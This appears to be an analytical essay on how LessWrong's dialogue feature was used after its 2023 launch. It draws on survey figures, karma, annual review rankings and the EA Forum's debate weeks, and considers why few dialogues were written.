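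People looking for a test should therefore choose one whose outcome they predict differently. Christiano and Yudkowsky did not disagree much about what would happen at the Olympiad. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed strongly about when AI could stand in for Kokotajlo's engineers, which is one reason their dinner test was better.

The concerned group and the sceptics were much closer about the long run. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within a thousand years. Much of their disagreement was about timing, which two essays arguing for and against "AI risk" could easily have missed.

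In 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027* published a joint statement with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had argued in "AI as Normal Technology" that AI will spread gradually, like earlier inventions. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* lists propositions that all five accept. They agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until much stronger systems exist, but that strong AGI would not be normal if developers built and deployed it in the near future. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved and that governments need to understand what AI companies are doing.

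The statement mostly describes what the two sides agree on, so it narrows the dispute without identifying what would change anyone's mind. If both sides accept that strong AGI arriving soon would be abnormal, they can argue instead about whether it will arrive soon. Wentworth's two comments with Yudkowsky similarly narrowed a dispute, on a smaller scale.

Narayanan had also discussed AI with Cotra, who spent much of the conversation suggesting observations and experiments. *A distillation of Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan*, a reader's attempt to identify Narayanan's key beliefs, names a bigger crux that the reader considered outside that discussion. The reader thought Narayanan does not find superintelligence a meaningful concept and sees little room for AI to do much better than people at most real tasks, such as forecasting or persuasion. If that is right, even a very successful experiment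 on one of Cotra's questions might barely change his mind. Like Wentworth's account of Christiano, this account is a guess until Narayanan confirms it, though it would be easy to ask him.

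## How much dialogues were used after launch

LessWrong users published at least twenty dialogues, and nearly all the well-known ones appeared between September and December 2023. A few were very popular with readers. But dialogues do not seem to have become a common way to argue on the site, and the people who built the feature went on to other projects. The most likely reason is that someone has to bring the participants together, and in 2023 that was usually a member of the LessWrong team.

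### Counting dialogues

Nobody seems to have published a full count. LessWrong has a tag for the dialogue format, but the tag's description dates from 2021 and covers invented conversations between fictional characters. One author writes every part in most of the roughly sixty tagged posts, and even *AI Timelines* lacks the tag. Only two tagged posts have titles that name two real users talking after the launch: *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss interpretability* and *After Alignment*, between Roger Dearnaley and Seth Herd.

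The team also wanted numbers, so it opened markets on the forecasting site Manifold. Jacob, who is apparently the developer Bird Concept, asked how many dialogues with at least 20 karma would appear between 6 and 14 September 2023. Other markets covered how much "non-drama" karma dialogues would earn in October and how many would have more than 200 karma by April 2024. The markets have resolved, but Jacob's list of them doesn't include the final counts. Someone at Manifold liked dialogues enough to draft a proposal to copy them.

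That leaves adding up titles. In *Announcing Dialogues*, Pace put the number before the launch at around ten. At least ten more followed by the end of the year:

- the dialogues on timelines, mechanistic interpretability, Wentworth's research, advocacy, uploading and agent foundations
- the one between lsusr and Ravid on rationality
- the two on the tag page
- *Trying to deconfuse some core AI x-risk problems*, which appeared on 17 October and probably grew out of Habryka's offer to discuss the basic case for AI risk

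The total of twenty leaves out the dialogue that niplav had not yet joined, any that people abandoned, and private conversations, such as those Habryka held in the editor without meaning to publish them. It may also leave out some of the six dialogues from the in-person event, though others could be among the titles above.

According to *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, LessWrong users wrote 6,264 posts that year, so twenty dialogues would be about 0.3% of them. Even if the true number of dialogues were ten times higher, they would make up only about 3%.

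It is harder to say how fast the number fell afterwards. The clearest later example is davidad's 2026 conversation about goodness, which seems to have used the dialogue editor. Dialogues from the launch period are easier to find because the team promoted them, so the decline probably looks steeper than it was. The whole site also became quieter for a while. *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* gives 4,826 posts for that year, 23% fewer than in 2023, so some fall in dialogues was to be expected.

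### Who knew how to start one

LessWrong's 2023 community survey asked people which of the site's features they already knew how to use. About 20% of the 389 people who answered that question knew how to make a dialogue. At the time, the "New Dialogue" button was directly below "New Post" in the menu.

The true share may have been lower than 20%, because anyone who knew none of the listed features had nothing to tick and may have skipped the question. Twenty per cent of the 389 people who answered is about 78, or 14% of all 558 survey respondents.

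People who answer such surveys are also not typical visitors. About three-quarters found the survey on LessWrong itself, and most of the rest came from chat servers and podcasts. They volunteered to fill out a long questionnaire about the community, so they probably knew the site better than most of its readers. But many wrote little there. Half of those who gave their karma had 20 points or fewer, and only 35% of respondents had ever published a post.

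This makes the 20% figure look less bad, because someone who has never written a post has little reason to learn how to write one with a partner. If everybody who knew how to make a dialogue had also published a post, they would make up about 40% of post writers. The survey's organiser thought LessWrong could explain its features better, and admitted to not knowing how to ban people from commenting on a post, another feature on the list. A member of the LessWrong team did not remember the site letting users view their reading history, and asked whether respondents who said they knew how to do so were making it up.

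The creator of a later Manifold market, *In the 2024 LessWrong survey*, was more critical, noting that the figure was only 20% even though the team had heavily promoted the feature. Traders could bet on what the figure would be a year later. Very few people did, and the most likely outcome, at 36%, was that the next survey would not include the question.

### Karma and the annual review

Karma varied a lot between dialogues. The interpretability dialogue between Nanda, Greenblatt and Shlegeris reached 168 points, and the one between Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius reached 113. *Trying to deconfuse some core AI x-risk problems* had 34 points and *After Alignment* had 17. Pace's poll of topics to argue about earned almost as many points as the dialogue between Nanda, Greenblatt and Shlegeris.

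Moderators curated at least three dialogues: *AI Timelines*, Kwa's conversation about MIRI, and the one between Elmore and Miles. The moderator who curated the Elmore and Miles dialogue thought LessWrong users tended to find advocacy distasteful, and that much of this distaste was bias. They also saw real risks in advocacy and wanted a follow-up dialogue on how to make it work. Curation brought the three dialogues to the site's email subscribers, but it is not independent evidence of their quality, because each included a member of the LessWrong team.

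The annual review is a better test, since users vote after the excitement of a launch has passed. The review of 2023 had 408 voters, who nominated 662 posts. Of those, 209 received both a positive total and at least one written review. The dialogue *AI Timelines* came ninth, well above several other kinds of written conversation from the same year.

| Post | Form | Place |
|---|---|---|
| *Please don't throw your mind away* | Invented conversation | 7th |
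| *AI Timelines* | Dialogue | 9th |
| *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* | Invented conversation | 15th |
| *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* | Summary of a private exchange | 39th |
| *Comp Sci in 2027* | Invented conversation | 60th |
| *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals* | Edited chat log | 142nd |

Of the fifteen dialogues from 2023 that can be identified by title, including the five that Pace linked to at the launch, only *AI Timelines* is in the ranking. Kwa's dialogue was curated but is not in the ranking. Neither is Elmore and Miles's, although traders on Manifold at one point gave it an 83% chance of finishing in the top fifty. A post needed a written review to be ranked, so these dialogues may have had supporters but no reviewer.

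One of the fifteen dialogues, or about 7%, made the ranking, compared with 3% of all posts. This comparison favors the dialogues, because most posts attract little notice and these dialogues were well known enough to identify. The ranking may include other dialogues, since it doesn't label them. Habryka is the first author of three likely ones, on making money from AGI (71st), AI companies' safety policies (176th) and a researcher's shares in DeepMind (198th).

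Comparing dialogues with essays by the same people is more informative. *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* ranks Wentworth's essay on the mathematics of natural abstractions 17th, Raemon's essay on learning through feedback 21st, and Charbel-Raphaël's essay against most of the usual arguments for interpretability 26th. It does not list Habryka's interview with Wentworth about the same research, Raemon's dialogue with Bird Concept on learning through feedback, or Charbel-Raphaël's dialogue with Lucius. In all three cases voters preferred the essay, or at least remembered it. This fits the complaint that dialogues are more fun to write than to read. But an essay often takes months of work, so the comparison does not show that a dialogue given the same effort would have done worse.

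### The Effective Altruism Forum's experiment

The Effective Altruism Forum adopted dialogues for its Donation Debate Week, from 21 to 28 November 2023. Readers were about to vote on how to divide a pot of donations among charities, and the forum's staff hoped that people who disagreed would debate in pairs first. They warned that they might remove the feature if few people used it. In the thread for finding partners, one user asked to debate patient philanthropy, the idea of investing money now to give more later.

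After the week's vote, in which 341 people took part, one voter wrote that they would have loved to read more debates comparing particular charities, such as two that work on animal welfare. The staff had hoped dialogues would encourage this kind of argument.

From 2024 the forum ran debate weeks as another way to get people arguing. Readers used a slider on the home page to mark how far they agreed with a statement, and were then asked to explain their vote in a comment. The most successful debate week, in October 2024, was about whether extra money should go to animal welfare or global health. It drew 564 votes, 25 posts and 814 comments on those posts, and accounted for almost 18% of the time people spent on the forum during the period measured. For another debate week, the staff invited the philosopher Will MacAskill and other experts to argue in the comments at a set time, which produced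 145 comments on one post.

The staff member who ran these events wanted long exchanges in which people changed their minds, much as Pace had wanted from dialogues. In a 2025 review of what had worked, the staff member praised the slider and the expert discussion but did not mention dialogues. The debate weeks took work to prepare, since choosing a fair question meant reading papers and consulting experts, and some readers found the animal welfare debate too combative. But readers could join with one click and didn't need to find a partner. These figures only measure participation, and many of the comments may have been less careful than a good dialogue. Still, the forum got far more people to explain a disagreement this way than it probably did with dialogues.

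### What the LessWrong team did next

In late 2023, a LessWrong developer described dialogues as the team's "big focus of late". About four people had worked on the site full-time for most of the previous two years, and the number had recently grown to about six. A new editor, a matching page, a party and a poll within two months were a lot of work for a team that small.

By March 2024, the team had moved the option to start a dialogue. A user commented that you now had to visit another person's profile and click "Dialogue", near the message button. This suited people who had already chosen a partner, but the option no longer appeared in the menu for writing an ordinary post. A later comment directed users to a separate Dialogues page instead.

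When Lightcone appealed for donations in late 2024, it made its case for LessWrong with traffic figures, praise for influential posts, and examples of important people who had read the site. It also quoted Rob Bensinger, who had said in 2021 that LessWrong made him more comfortable publishing "dialogue-style writing". He meant invented conversations such as Yudkowsky's *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, which came out years before the dialogue feature. Lightcone noted that many measures of activity had peaked in 2023, the year dialogues launched, partly because of the interest in AI that followed the release of ChatGPT.

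The December 2025 appeal listed the year's three biggest programming projects for LessWrong, none of which was about dialogues. The team had spent about eight months of staff time rebuilding much of the site's underlying code, and had also improved the moderators' tools and added a feed to the front page. Most of the other work on the site was moderation, because the amount of new material had more than tripled and much of it broke the rules on AI-written text. Lightcone had also designed the website for Kokotajlo's scenario, *AI 2027*, which received more than nine million views and probably reached far more readers than any dialogue.

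LessWrong had almost twice as many visitors in 2025 as in 2024, so a lack of readers cannot explain why the team did not make dialogues a top priority again.

### Whether the feature still works

If davidad and his partner did use the dialogue editor, people could still write dialogues for at least part of 2026. It is less certain whether they still can, because the site moved to a new editor in March. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* explains that the site replaced the software behind its old editor, on which the dialogue format had been built, and that posts now save automatically while the writer is online. If this also applies to dialogues, it would remove one of the old risks of writing them over several days. It would help to open a test draft with the other participant before the day of a planned dialogue, and to have a shared document ready in case the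 editor fails.

It is unclear whether dialogue matching still produces matches. The team introduced it as an experiment, and it needed many people to keep visiting the page, so a private message is more likely to work.

The Effective Altruism Forum's version of dialogues may not last. In *EA Forum Update*, Etherington (2026) announced in June that the forum was moving to a new codebase after years of developing its software alongside LessWrong's. The old code was expensive to run and slow to fix, and the forum had less than one full-time engineer, which is a good reason to leave a little-used feature out of the new code.

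### Why people wrote so few

In *New LessWrong feature*, the team hypothesized that there was a "dialogue overhang", meaning that important conversations were not happening because nobody had arranged them. The team wrote this soon after the launch, before there was a long record of use. Other explanations come from users or have to be inferred from what happened.

Low awareness must have limited use somewhat, but it does not explain much. If the 78 survey respondents who knew how to make a dialogue had each taken part in one, in pairs, they would have written 39, about twice as many as can be counted. About twenty people also showed interest under the launch post by offering topics or offering to interview others. They could have written ten dialogues by pairing off, and one of them soon reported working on one. Awareness also depends on use, because people learn about a feature when they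 see others using it.

Users also complained that dialogues earned too little karma for the work involved. *AI Timelines* took four people three hours each, or twelve hours of expert time before editing. But low karma cannot be the whole problem, since some dialogues earned over a hundred points. Low karma probably discouraged less famous writers most. Dearnaley and Herd, for example, received 17 points for a dialogue that takes 25 minutes to read.

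The need for a partner seems more important. Both people have to want to discuss the same question at roughly the same time. One reader of the matching announcement asked the team to collect time zones or calendars because users live all over the world. A potential partner can also decline, whereas anyone can write an essay or reply to a comment without permission.

In 2023, the LessWrong team did much of this work. A team member took part in or facilitated at least ten of the fifteen dialogues identified by title, including all five from before the launch. Jacob also opened a prediction market on which team member would be responsible for the highest-karma dialogue by 1 December. A few pairs managed without the team's help. But when the team turned to other projects, dialogues lost the people who had been sending most of the invitations. No experiment has tested this explanation, but it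 accounts for the burst of good dialogues in 2023 and the scarcity of later ones better than karma or awareness does.

People who wanted to argue also had alternatives to written dialogues. Elmore and Miles switched to speaking partway through theirs. Kokotajlo and Erdil found their best test over dinner, and they debated again in 2026 on a podcast, where the host chose the questions and arranged the recording. Speaking is faster than typing, and a podcast already has an audience. Written dialogues need other advantages to compete, such as time to think or a text that readers can check line by line.

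The form remained popular with writers who worked alone. In February 2025, Steven Byrnes published a "self-dialogue" in which he argued both sides of whether certain ways of training AI would produce scheming. That October, an invented debate by Yudkowsky about the safety of "fleshlings" earned 258 points, more than the interpretability dialogue. An author who writes every part doesn't have to wait for replies, but has no partner to raise a crux the author hasn't thought of.
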